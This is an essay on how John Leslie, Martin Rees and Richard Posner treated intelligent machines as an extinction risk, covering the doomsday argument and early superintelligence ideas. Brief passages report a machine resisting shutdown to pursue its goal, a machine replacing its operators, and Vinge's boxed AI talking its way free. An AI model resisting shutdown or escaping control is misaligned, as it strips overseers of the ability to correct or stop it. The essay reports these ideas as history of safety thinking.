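# How Leslie, Rees and Posner treated AI as an extinction risk

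## Who were Leslie, Rees and Posner, and what ideas about AI were in circulation?

Between 1996 and 2004, three prominent scholars, none of them a computer scientist, each published a survey of threats to humanity. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the United States), and the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. The books cover war, plague, asteroids, climate change and accidents in physics laboratories, and all three discuss intelligent machines. They came out while a small number of writers were developing AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of those writers had ties to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits such as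 ageing.

### The three authors

Leslie came to the subject of extinction through cosmology. He studied psychology and philosophy at Oxford, taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario, and is a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada. His fields, according to Closer To Truth's *John Leslie*, include the idea that many universes exist and the probability theory of how long humankind will last. A month before his book appeared, Leslie (1996) wrote in *The end is nigh* that he had first guessed the risk of extinction within five centuries at 5 per cent. He raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, the cosmologist Brandon Carter's claim that our place in the order of human births makes early extinction more probable. He also thought his own profession added to the danger with ethical theories on which the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy, "assuming that anyone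 listened to philosophers".

Two of the seven chapters in Leslie's *The End of the World* list the dangers. The rest discuss how to judge them, why anyone should want human history to continue, the doomsday argument, and the logic of nuclear revenge. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). It includes seven well-recognised risks, seven natural disasters, nine man-made disasters (computers among them), and a group of risks from religion and philosophy. Bracewell also quotes the book's estimate that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which is slightly more optimistic than the article's estimate.

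Rees was one of the best-known scientists in Britain when he wrote his survey. Born in 1942, he has spent much of his career at Cambridge, and Palladium's *The Institutions of Science With Lord Martin Rees* (2022) credits him with work that helped to disprove the Steady State theory, the old rival of the Big Bang. He held the honorary post of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, according to the publisher's page for Rees (2004), the paperback of the survey. In the two years after the survey first appeared, he became Master of Trinity College, president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords. He later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the author's note to Rees's *Preface* (2023) records. He and Leslie shared an interest in cosmology, and Leslie discussed Rees's work in a January 1998 article that appears on London Review of Books' *John Leslie*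 page.

In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, Rees said that the book grew out of years of talks to students and others on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment. He said he wrote it as "a generally concerned scientist" and tried to quote experts where the science was not his own. He was most troubled that new technology would let a single person cause a catastrophe. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the article that announced the book, he warned that even one embittered loner could be too many in a world open to new "bio" and "cyber" threats.

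The publisher's abstract for Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003) gives humanity an even chance of surviving the next century, which is the book's most famous number. Rees gave Vision a milder estimate. He saw an even chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. Tickell (2003), in a sceptical review called *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, pointed out that the book's title had originally ended with a question mark, and thought that the publishers wanted to frighten readers. The difference between the two estimates matters when comparing Rees with Leslie, whose percentages measure the chance that the human species dies out. Rees's 50 per cent mostly measures the chance that civilisation collapses, which people could survive.

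Ronald Reagan appointed Posner in 1981 to the federal appeals court in Chicago, where he was a judge until 2017. He wrote more than 3,000 judicial opinions, 500 articles and 50 books, according to The Times of Israel's *Richard Posner, prominent US appeals court judge and legal scholar, dies*. He was a founder of law and economics, the school that analyses legal rules by their costs and incentives. Drezner, in *Richard Posner, R.I.P*, reports a count from 2000 in which Posner was the most-cited legal scholar of the second half of the twentieth century, with almost twice as many citations as the runner-up. He died in November 2026, aged 87.

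Reading Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel in which an engineered plague kills nearly everyone, prompted Posner to write his book, according to Publishers Weekly. But WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) reports his warning that science fiction, where the disaster often doesn't happen, lulls people into underrating the real thing. Posner thought the number of extreme catastrophes with a more than negligible probability this century was "alarmingly great" (quoted in Complete Review's *Catastrophe*), and that governments were doing little about them. He recommended cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, weighted by the probability of that harm. He also wanted lawyers to learn more science, and proposed a national centre for assessing catastrophic risks.

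The four chapters of the 2005 reissue of Posner's *Catastrophe* cover, in order, what the risks are, why so little is being done about them, how to evaluate them and how to reduce them. The publisher's description of the original 2004 hardback ends a list of possible extinction events with "even conquest by superintelligent robots". The publisher seems to have had doubts about the robots, since its description of the reissue leaves them out but keeps the asteroid, the runaway warming, the nanomachines, the smallpox and the particle accelerator.

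### Why general surveys appeared after the Cold War

Nuclear weapons were still considered a major threat after the Cold War, but their place among other threats changed. Leslie observed that the bombs still existed after the Soviet collapse, that accidental war might be likelier than ever, and that the weapons were spreading to poor countries. Rees thought that the risk of an exchange of tens of thousands of warheads had fallen for the time being, but that the risk of a few going off in a regional war had grown. Several smaller or less certain dangers had replaced a single overwhelming one, which is probably part of why a general survey became a natural book to write. This is an inference, since neither man gives it as his motive.

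Meanwhile, scientists in several fields had identified possible disasters. In 1983 atmospheric scientists predicted nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Most geologists had come to think that an asteroid or comet killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. Gene splicing made new diseases possible. Leslie imagined an aggressor that vaccinates its own people, releases such a disease as an aerosol, and then finds that the vaccine does not work. Quill and Quire, the Canadian book-trade magazine, saw his book as part of a general gloom about burning rainforests, the Ebola virus, genetic engineers and terrorists.

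The oddest scenarios came from high-energy physics. In one, an accelerator makes a small lump of quark matter, which converts everything it touches into more of itself until nothing is left of the earth. In another, a field that fills all of space is stable, but not at its lowest energy level. A violent enough collision dislodges it, and a bubble of altered space spreads at nearly the speed of light. The usual reply is that cosmic rays would already have set off such a disaster if it were possible, but this did not fully reassure Leslie. He argued that any quark matter made by cosmic rays would appear as tiny lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow. He also held that collisions between cosmic rays had never reached the energy needed to dislodge the field, though some physicists expected accelerators to reach it within two centuries. The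 subject became practical in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. Posner used RHIC as the worked example in his chapter on cost-benefit analysis.

These dangers have little in common physically, but the argument for worrying about each has the same form. The probability is small or unknown, the loss would be unlimited, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. An author who accepts this argument for quark matter has no obvious reason to reject it for nanotechnology (the "grey goo" of tiny machines that copy themselves without end) or for robots.

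### What a reader could have known about intelligent machines

The fear that machines will replace people is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler proposed in 1863 that humanity destroy every machine before it was too late. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), collects the main statements of the idea from Butler to 1993. The more modern ones are about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

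The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that once people have built a machine that is good enough at design, they can set it to designing a better one, which will start a runaway series of improvements. In 1965 he called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he argued that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

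Good's remark about the switch is an early form of what researchers now call instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to seek resources and preserve itself. The machine resists being switched off because it cannot do its task, whatever the task is, once it is off. It needs no hatred of people or built-in wish to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the idea in 2012, so none of the three books could have used the name. Readers could still have met the idea in fiction, since lukeprog finds it in *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel about a program that spreads through computer networks.

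Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would bring a "singularity", a point beyond which people could no longer foresee events. He did not believe anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers and who, over years of his own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that also set him free.

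Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when robots would match human abilities. He compared the circuitry of the human retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that the retina performs a billion computations per second, about the power of an average supercomputer in 1993. A whole brain would need ten thousand times as much. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so that gap would close in a little under thirty years. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of robots, with the abilities of reptiles from 2000, mammals from 2010, primates from 2020 and humans from 2030. He did not regret this prospect, and described the machines as possibly a "worthy successor" to humanity. In his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988), he had conceded that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued for building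 them anyway because a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving asteroids and plagues.

These ideas were not obscure by the end of the decade. In March 1999 the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* reviewed three new books on machine intelligence, including one by Moravec and another by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with their machines. He also reprinted a bleak passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how humanity might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide.

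That passage disturbed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* in April 2000, Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three can copy themselves and so, unlike a bomb, multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which individuals and small groups could obtain. His fear resembles Rees's worry about the lone actor, and Rees names both Joy and Kurzweil, as John Walker's notes on Rees's book at Fourmilab mention.

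Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, were less visible to outsiders. In 1998 Bostrom had published an estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had published a long proposal called *Creating Friendly AI*. Both developed ideas discussed on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early organised group of transhumanists. The list opened in 1991, and its members agreed to keep the early discussions private, so Leslie, a philosopher in Guelph, could buy Moravec's book but could not look up the Extropians' discussions of it.

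In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term existential risk for a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Existential risk differs from extinction risk, most sharply in the case of AI. A permanent tyranny that left billions alive would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. If Moravec's robots replaced us, humans would be extinct, but Earth-originating intelligent life would continue, and whether anything of value had been lost would depend on what one thought of the robots.

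The first question about the three surveys is how seriously they treat AI, that is, whether they give an argument, a probability and a remedy or only mention intelligent machines in a list. The second is whether Leslie, Rees and Posner came to the subject independently of the transhumanists. By 2004, people could learn from a newspaper, without reading the Extropians' mailing list, that machines might supplant humans. But newspapers were reviewing books by Moravec and Kurzweil, whom transhumanists read and admired, so a writer who had never met a transhumanist could still have taken the idea from those books.

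## How did Leslie treat computers as a threat to human survival?

Leslie described three separate dangers from computers, only one of which involves machines that think. He put all three into one paragraph of the article that announced his book, directly after a passage on grey goo. He thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, and wrote that the main threat in the near future came from full-sized computers.

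### Weapons, breakdowns and replacement

Leslie wrote that computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree kept secret from the public. He did not describe the accident he feared, but it was presumably like the accidental war he mentioned elsewhere in the article, with a fault in a warning or launch system setting off a nuclear exchange. Such a system can be dangerous without being intelligent if it is wrong when people trust it. The secrecy makes the risk hard to estimate, since outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision the computers make.

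Leslie also wrote that computers ran "increasingly important information systems which might break down catastrophically". Smith (1998) criticised him on the subject of computer failure, and a note in Smith's critical notice of the book, *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, records Leslie's reply. Leslie quoted a September 1996 press report on the millennium bug. Programs with this fault stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. The most extreme forecasts in the report were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and whole societies would be paralysed. The US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control.

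In hindsight this was a poor example, because January 2000 passed with only minor failures. Even the extreme forecast describes paralysis rather than extinction. A breakdown could threaten the species only if people depended on the systems so completely that they could not feed themselves without them. Leslie seems to have had this kind of dependence in mind. In the Times Higher Education review's list of risks from his book, the entry after computers is a disaster from any other technology, "perhaps just agricultural", that had become crucial to human survival.

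The remaining danger, that computers would replace humans, is part of the history of AI safety. Leslie reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace all of us, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert, whom Leslie did not name, had announced that he was working towards this. The description would fit Moravec, who had argued for building such machines while conceding that they threaten our existence. Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves".

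The idea that a computer might try to replace people is as close as the article comes to the modern worry about AI, but Leslie gave no reason why a computer would try. He may have meant that designers who favour replacement would build machines with that aim, or that the machines would arrive at it by themselves. The first reading, which places the fault mainly with the people who build the machines, fits the paragraph better, because Leslie had just described human advocates of replacement and turned next to their philosophical mistakes.

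*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, discusses writers who looked forward to a "post-biological" age. It treats their prediction of the end of humanity as less remarkable than their "wholehearted advocacy of that result".

Chapter 2 of Leslie's book, "Other Dangers", follows a chapter on war, pollution and disease. The reviewer lists "Disasters connected with computers" among the man-made risks that Leslie thought people often fail to recognise, and nuclear war among the risks that everyone knows about. The list does not divide the computer entry further, so the three-part division comes from the article. Smith's note shows that Leslie was still arguing that crashes and runaway weapons were a danger after the book came out. But his summary of the threats in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) mentioned only one danger from computers, that of "computers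 replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable".

### Bad philosophy as a cause of extinction

Some people welcomed the idea of computers replacing us, partly because they thought computers would be happier than we are. Leslie objected that it was "far from clear" that even a very clever computer would have any consciousness. A machine that experiences nothing is not happy, however well it reasons, and its life could not be worth living. If the computers that replaced us were not conscious, they might fill the galaxy with engineering that was neither good nor bad for anyone.

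Leslie did not claim that a conscious computer is impossible, and his opposition to replacing humans with computers does not depend on that claim. Replacement would gain whatever extra happiness the machines had over us if they were conscious, but it would destroy everything of value, with nobody left to reverse it, if they were not. Their cleverness would not tell us whether they were conscious, since they would be clever either way. Leslie gave the point a single sentence and did not make this comparison, but it is the natural way to get from his doubt about machine consciousness to his opposition.

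According to Reilly (1998) in *The Long View*, Leslie's book contains a utilitarian theory of ethics that Leslie held to be objectively true. Leslie attacked the political philosopher John Rawls because Rawls's principle of fairness creates no particular duty to raise overall well-being, and does not imply that a large population is better than an empty world. If computers would have better lives than ours, Leslie's views would count in favour of letting them replace us, and he could hardly object merely because they are not human. His case against replacement therefore depends mainly on his doubt that computers would be conscious, though he discussed it only briefly. Many philosophers of mind would reject that doubt, since they think the right organisation produces a mind whatever material it runs on.

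Leslie's second charge of bad philosophy, which he made more confidently, was against ethical theory. He complained that many philosophers now saw ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between people, if there are any people. They taught that merely possible people cannot have anything as real as a right to be born. On this view, if the ozone layer vanished and the human race died out, the generations that never existed would have no complaint. The book's list of philosophical risks includes Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism, the view that ethics should aim only at reducing suffering. Reilly summarises one argument of this kind, which is that any human population will contain some unhappy people, so it would be better to have no population at all.

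The two mistakes make each other more dangerous. Someone who wrongly believes that computers are conscious has a reason to build computers to replace us, and anyone who believes that extinction is no tragedy has no strong reason to prevent this, even after learning that the machines feel nothing. A negative utilitarian might even prefer such machines because they cannot suffer.

Ethical theories could affect whether humanity survives. As Reilly explains the book, survival could require somebody to make a deliberate choice that involves sacrifice, such as restructuring an economy to limit global warming or declining to answer a nuclear strike with a second one. Leslie complained that the leading ethical theories gave people making such choices no rational grounds for keeping the human race going. The same problem would arise in deciding whether to stop building a machine.

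### The doomsday argument with Leslie's numbers

The doomsday argument applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. Reilly repeats one of the book's many lottery examples. In it, you think a lottery is 98 per cent likely to have 1,000 entrants and 2 per cent likely to have only ten. Your name is then among the first three drawn. The chance of that was 3 in 10 in the small lottery and 3 in 1,000 in the large one, so the evidence favours the small lottery by a factor of 100. The odds that the lottery is small rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of about 67 per cent.

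In Carter's argument, your place in the order of human births corresponds to the drawn name. Leslie noted that, because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If the human race died out soon, one human in ten would have lived when you do, and your position would be fairly ordinary. If it survived long enough, the share would perhaps be only one in 10,000, or fewer than one in ten million if it spread across the galaxy. Leslie's principle is that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional when an easily believable alternative makes us ordinary.

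With his first guess of 5 per cent and the more cautious of his two figures for long survival, the calculation runs as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of living now | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 5% | 1 in 10 | 0.005 | 98.1% |
| Long survival | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000095 | 1.9% |

The last column comes from dividing each product by the sum of the two. The evidence is 1,000 times more likely if extinction comes early, which outweighs the starting odds of 19 to 1 against early extinction. Using one in ten million instead of one in 10,000 raises the probability of early extinction to 99.998 per cent.

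Leslie called his starting figure a "guesstimate". He declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total could not exceed 100 per cent. In the Times Higher Education review, Bracewell found this feeble, since actuaries routinely combine several risks of death, year by year, into one life expectancy. Bracewell had a point, because two independent risks of 10 per cent make a total risk of 19 per cent, and no number of such risks can add up to more than 100 per cent.

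### Why Leslie stopped at 30 or 40 per cent

Leslie did not believe the 98 per cent figure, mainly because the future may not be settled yet. The lottery has a definite number of entrants before anyone draws a name. If the world is indeterministic, so that its present state does not fix what happens next, there may not yet be a definite number of humans who will ever live, and it is unclear what being "early" among them would mean. In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, Leslie admitted that the argument is weaker if there is no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about how many humans there will be.

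He thought this weakened the argument without destroying it. An e-mail of August 1998, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, explains his two extremes. If the world is deterministic, the argument applies straightforwardly. If the world is radically indeterministic, the probabilities are just those that physics gives, and your place in the order of births does not change them. Someone unsure which kind of world this is should end up somewhere in between.

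A rough calculation, which is not Leslie's own method, illustrates how this could produce his figures. Suppose the risk is 98 per cent if the outcome is already settled and 5 per cent if it is not. Someone who thinks there is about a 27 per cent chance that the outcome is settled will put the overall risk at 30 per cent. If they raise that chance to about 38 per cent, the overall risk rises to 40 per cent.

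Both totals are Leslie's. The article gives 40 per cent, and the book gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, which implies 30 per cent. Smith confirms the 30 per cent figure from a private communication, in which Leslie said that his estimate was 5 per cent before the doomsday argument and 30 per cent after it, and that it would have been higher but for indeterminism. So Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, was right to report 30 per cent as the book's figure and to add that it depended partly on the doomsday argument. Leslie gave no reason for the difference between the article and the book, and there may not be one, since the estimates are so rough.

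The 98 per cent is also too high because the table allows only two futures, one very short and one enormously long. The people alive today would be one in 10,000 of all humans only if the human race lasted for hundreds of thousands of years at its present size, or colonised space. Suppose we add a middle future in which it lasts some thousands of years and today's people are one in 100. If early extinction keeps its prior probability of 5 per cent, and the middle and long futures get 45 and 50 per cent, Bayes' rule puts early extinction at about 52 per cent and the middle future at about 47. The argument is still strong evidence against a very long future, but it gives us much less information about the next five centuries.

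Leslie's later statements moved in this direction. In 1999 he wrote that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries, despite the argument. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, thought it safe to conclude only that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", and that we should work to make them as high as possible. He had never been a fatalist. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, sees a resemblance to Leslie in the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries.

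### Objections and replies

Leslie spent most of two chapters defending the argument. The philosopher Antony Flew, whom Smith quotes in another note, remarked that people had often and fiercely challenged it, but said it seemed to him "manifestly valid".

A common objection is that an ancient Roman could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. According to Reilly, Leslie replied that the Roman's position really was unlikely, and that the population explosion has since changed the odds. The reply is better than it may sound, because a rule of probability can mislead a few people and still be a good rule. If every human who ever lives bets against being among the first 0.01 per cent, 99.99 per cent of them will win. The Romans who lost would have been unlucky, but that doesn't mean they reasoned badly. Like them, we cannot know whether we are among the unlucky ones.

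Reilly also thought that the argument makes most sense if population grows geometrically, and the later editor of his review objected that populations tend to level off. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Leslie's article allows for a population that stays at its present size. Enough centuries at that size would also make us exceptionally early. The argument does, however, need the total number of humans to be finite. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) conceded that the reasoning may break down for an infinite sequence of experiences. He welcomed this limit because he was defending the possibility of an endless afterlife.

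A more serious objection is that human births, unlike lottery draws, have no mechanism that gives each one an equal chance. Leslie held that being born is enough like having your name drawn from an urn for the same reasoning to apply. *Do doomsday's proponents think we were born yesterday?* (2001) attacks this premise by arguing that parallel reasoning leads from it to a second conclusion that is too dubious to accept.

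Bostrom partly defended Leslie's use of the urn. His annotated bibliography, *Preprint archive*, replies to one critic that the argument relies on random sampling only as a metaphor. A person who does not know where he stands in a group can treat himself as a typical member of it, even if nobody drew lots. Leslie had supported this reasoning with a thought experiment in which people enter a large group or a small one without knowing which, and each has good grounds for believing that he is in the large one. Leslie drew the paradoxical conclusion that people in both groups could be justified in thinking their own group the large one. Bostrom called that inference fallacious. He argued that in a very wide range of cases, the assumption shared by the thought experiment and the doomsday argument does not produce such paradoxes, which might give the doomsday argument some indirect support.

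In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom wrote that Leslie had satisfactorily answered most of the objections, and concentrated on three matters that he thought still needed work. Two of these were whether the argument requires that there be no observers outside the human race, and the self-indication assumption. This assumption holds that your existence is evidence that many people exist, because a world with more people had more chances to include you. On Leslie's figures, long survival produces 1,000 times as many people as early extinction, so under this assumption your existence favours long survival by a factor of 1,000. That cancels the equal factor by which your early position favours extinction, and the risk returns to exactly 5 per cent.

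This assumption is probably the neatest way out of the doomsday argument, and according to Bostrom's bibliography several authors seem to have found it independently. But it has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them they needn't run an experiment, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times likelier to be true. The physicist Ken Olum accepted this consequence to keep the assumption. Bostrom rejected the assumption, but also came to think the doomsday argument inconclusive.

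The reference class, the set of beings among whom you should count yourself typical, determines what Leslie's doomsday argument implies about AI.

### Does the argument single out AI?

The doomsday argument raises the estimated total risk of early extinction without identifying the cause. Your position in the order of births would be just as ordinary if a plague ended the human race as if computers did. Suppose that computers accounted for half a percentage point (an invented figure) of Leslie's original 5 per cent. If the total rises to 30 per cent, their share rises to 3 percentage points, still a tenth of the total. Someone who thought computers a negligible danger compared with nuclear war would have no reason to change that ranking.

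The argument raises the probability of an early catastrophe slightly more than that of a late one, because fewer humans will ever have lived if the catastrophe comes early. Leslie expected danger from computers sooner than from grey goo, so the argument raises the risk from computers by a slightly larger factor, as it does for anything else that might kill us soon. The larger factor is less than twice the smaller, because a few more centuries at the present population would not double the number of humans who have ever lived.

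Unlike plagues and asteroids, machines might themselves be observers. If conscious machines replaced us and spread across the galaxy, and if they belong in the same reference class as humans, then nearly all observers would be machines that lived long after us. We would be exceptionally early, just as we would be in a galaxy full of human colonists, and the doomsday argument would make that future less probable. If the machines are not conscious, or do not belong in the class for some other reason, the series of observers ends with the last human. Replacement would then be an ordinary extinction, which the argument would make more probable.

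Leslie's doubt about whether machines would be conscious also affects how the doomsday argument applies to them. The argument makes it more likely that machines with no inner life will replace humans, as he feared, and less likely that vast numbers of happy machines will, as the enthusiasts hoped.

Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in August 1998, using "bio" for minds like ours and "postbio" for the minds that might succeed them. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, reasoned that if both kinds belong to one class, then finding yourself to be a bio mind indicates that postbio minds will not vastly outnumber bio ones. He called the choice of class "a deep problem" and suspected that there was a loophole for transhumanists if postbio minds were fundamentally different. Hanson, who had just reread Leslie's book, objected to putting bio and postbio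 minds in the same class.

Some pessimism remains even if biological minds are counted separately from machine minds. In an earlier message, to which Bostrom replied on 13 August, Hanson worked out what a typical biological mind should expect if it compares itself only with other biological minds. If the population keeps growing exponentially, most such minds live near the end, so biological intelligence should last only a few more decades. The argument does not distinguish between machines exterminating people and people gradually and willingly turning into machines.

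## How did Rees treat superintelligent machines in Our Final Century?

Rees counted superintelligent machines among the threats to humanity, but he worried more about people who might misuse biology, and he did not side with the writers who were most certain that such machines were coming. The library catalogue entry for his book lists twelve chapters, including ones on asteroid impacts, "terror and error" and "the doomsday philosophers". No chapter title mentions computers or robots.

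### Machines among the new technologies

Coverage of the book still mentioned the machines. The Independent's April 2003 review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, names three technologies that each threaten humanity in their own way: genetically modified organisms, the tiny self-copying machines of nanotechnology, and super-intelligent robots. Joy had grouped the same three fields three years earlier. A news report from the time of publication, which the website Brothers Judd reposted, lists "rogue machines" among Rees's biggest threats, alongside nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and genetic engineering that could alter human character.

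According to the news report, any of these could result from an innocent error or from the act of one malevolent person. On this account, a machine would go rogue because somebody built it carelessly or wanted it to do harm. Leslie had instead blamed enthusiasts who think it would be good for computers to replace us. Rees's "innocent error" could include the case that later worried AI safety researchers, in which well-meaning designers give a capable machine the wrong goal. A few sentences in a news report aren't enough to show that he had this case in mind.

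In the article that announced the book, Rees did not list intelligent machines as a hazard. He warned that engineered airborne viruses could wipe out populations, and that new techniques might change human character far more effectively than the drugs of the day. He thought chip implants might be modifying people's minds by the middle of the century. Machines appear in the article mainly as a hope. Rees imagined aliens watching the earth and wondering whether the small metal objects leaving it would one day start new oases of life, through "genetically engineered life or exotic machines", until a "green sphere" filled the galaxy. With only one page, Rees presumably picked the dangers he took most seriously, so the omission is some evidence of how he ranked AI, but it is weak evidence because a short article has to leave out most of a book.

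Rees's hopes for the distant future affect what he would count as a disaster. In the book, he compared us to the first aquatic creatures that crawled onto dry land in the Silurian era. They may have been unimpressive, but if something had wiped them out, the evolution of all land animals would have been in jeopardy. He wrote that "the post-human potential is so immense" that not even a misanthrope would want human actions to foreclose it. In this comparison, humans matter partly because of what may come after them, so Rees could hardly object to every future in which something else succeeds us. He feared that we would die out and leave no successors. His "exotic machines" suggest that some successors might not be biological.

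Leslie had judged such futures by whether the successors would be conscious. Rees instead described a choice between a universe filled with "ever more complex and subtle forms of life" and one as empty as the earth's first sterile seas. Unconscious machines don't fit easily into either option, because they could be very complex without having what Leslie would call a life worth living.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the Rapture

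Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and existential risk, describes Rees as "a little more sceptical" than the early theorists of ultraintelligence and the singularity. Burden supports this with two remarks from *Our Final Century*. Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and later compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world.

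These remarks most clearly express doubt about the way the forecast's supporters talk, though they could also express doubt about the forecast itself or its timing. "Fringe" describes where two men stand relative to respectable opinion, and the Rapture is a comparison with a kind of faith. In his notes at Fourmilab, Walker, a hostile reader, complained that Rees attached an approving or disdainful label to almost everyone he named, with Kurzweil a "guru" and Joy the co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Walker may have read too much into some of the labels, since Joy's simply describes his career, but "guru" fits the comparison with religion.

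Rees was probably also objecting to the predicted timing. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, and Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. Burden also mentions Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, but Kurzweil published that date in 2005, so Rees can't have been replying to it. The comparison to the Rapture fits such forecasts because both involve a sudden event that changes everything and that many believers expect to live to see.

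Rees does not seem to have rejected the forecast that machines could surpass us. He would have had no reason to include superintelligent machines among the threats if he had thought them impossible. He told Vision that what was then science fiction might not be in 50 years, and that this made all predictions more uncertain. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that people who disagree about advanced AI disagree about the "rate of travel" and not the direction. He might have changed his mind in the twelve years after 2003, so this essay cannot settle what he meant then, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence. He most likely accepted the possibility but doubted forecasters' confidence and their dates.

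Comparing the singularity to the Rapture does not answer Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because someone who believes in one with religious fervour may still be right. A sceptic needs a reason to reject the argument, such as that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the process slows down instead of accelerating. Burden defends Rees on other grounds, calling his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the early ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. That lack of support justifies being unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen, rather than being confident that it won't. Rees does not appear to have been confident of that, since he kept the machines on his list.

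### One person with a virus

Rees put first the danger that advanced technology would give individuals the destructive power that only superpowers had once held. In the announcement article he imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act, or even mistake, could kill everyone. He thought such a world might be too unstable ever to come about, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. But long before technology reached that point, he expected, millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. A "fanatic or weirdo" with the mentality of someone who designs computer viruses could do so without an organisation's help.

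*Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, the South China Morning Post's review of the book, opens with a former CIA director's remark that the West had slain the dragon at the end of the Cold War but was now living in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. The image suits Rees's argument, which is mainly about how many people could cause a catastrophe. Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands - even millions" of people would be capable of causing a biological one. If each of N people independently has a small chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

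Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million. With 1,000 capable people, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century. With a million capable people, it is about 63 per cent in a single year. The risk is higher in the second case because more people have the technology, even though none of them is more malicious or careless than those in the first.

Rees expected these disasters to wear society down. In the article he argued that the media would amplify the psychological and economic damage, that people would know nobody could prevent the next attack, and that society might corrode and regress under that pressure. Civilisation could collapse this way without any one attack killing a large share of humanity. A superintelligent machine would be dangerous in almost the opposite way, since a single, sufficiently capable system could be decisive, however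 few people were able to build one.

### The wager with Pinker

Rees posted part of this forecast on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future. He predicted that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment but excluded indirect deaths. The news report on Brothers Judd therefore overstated the prediction by describing it as a claim that a single incident would have killed a million people by 2020.

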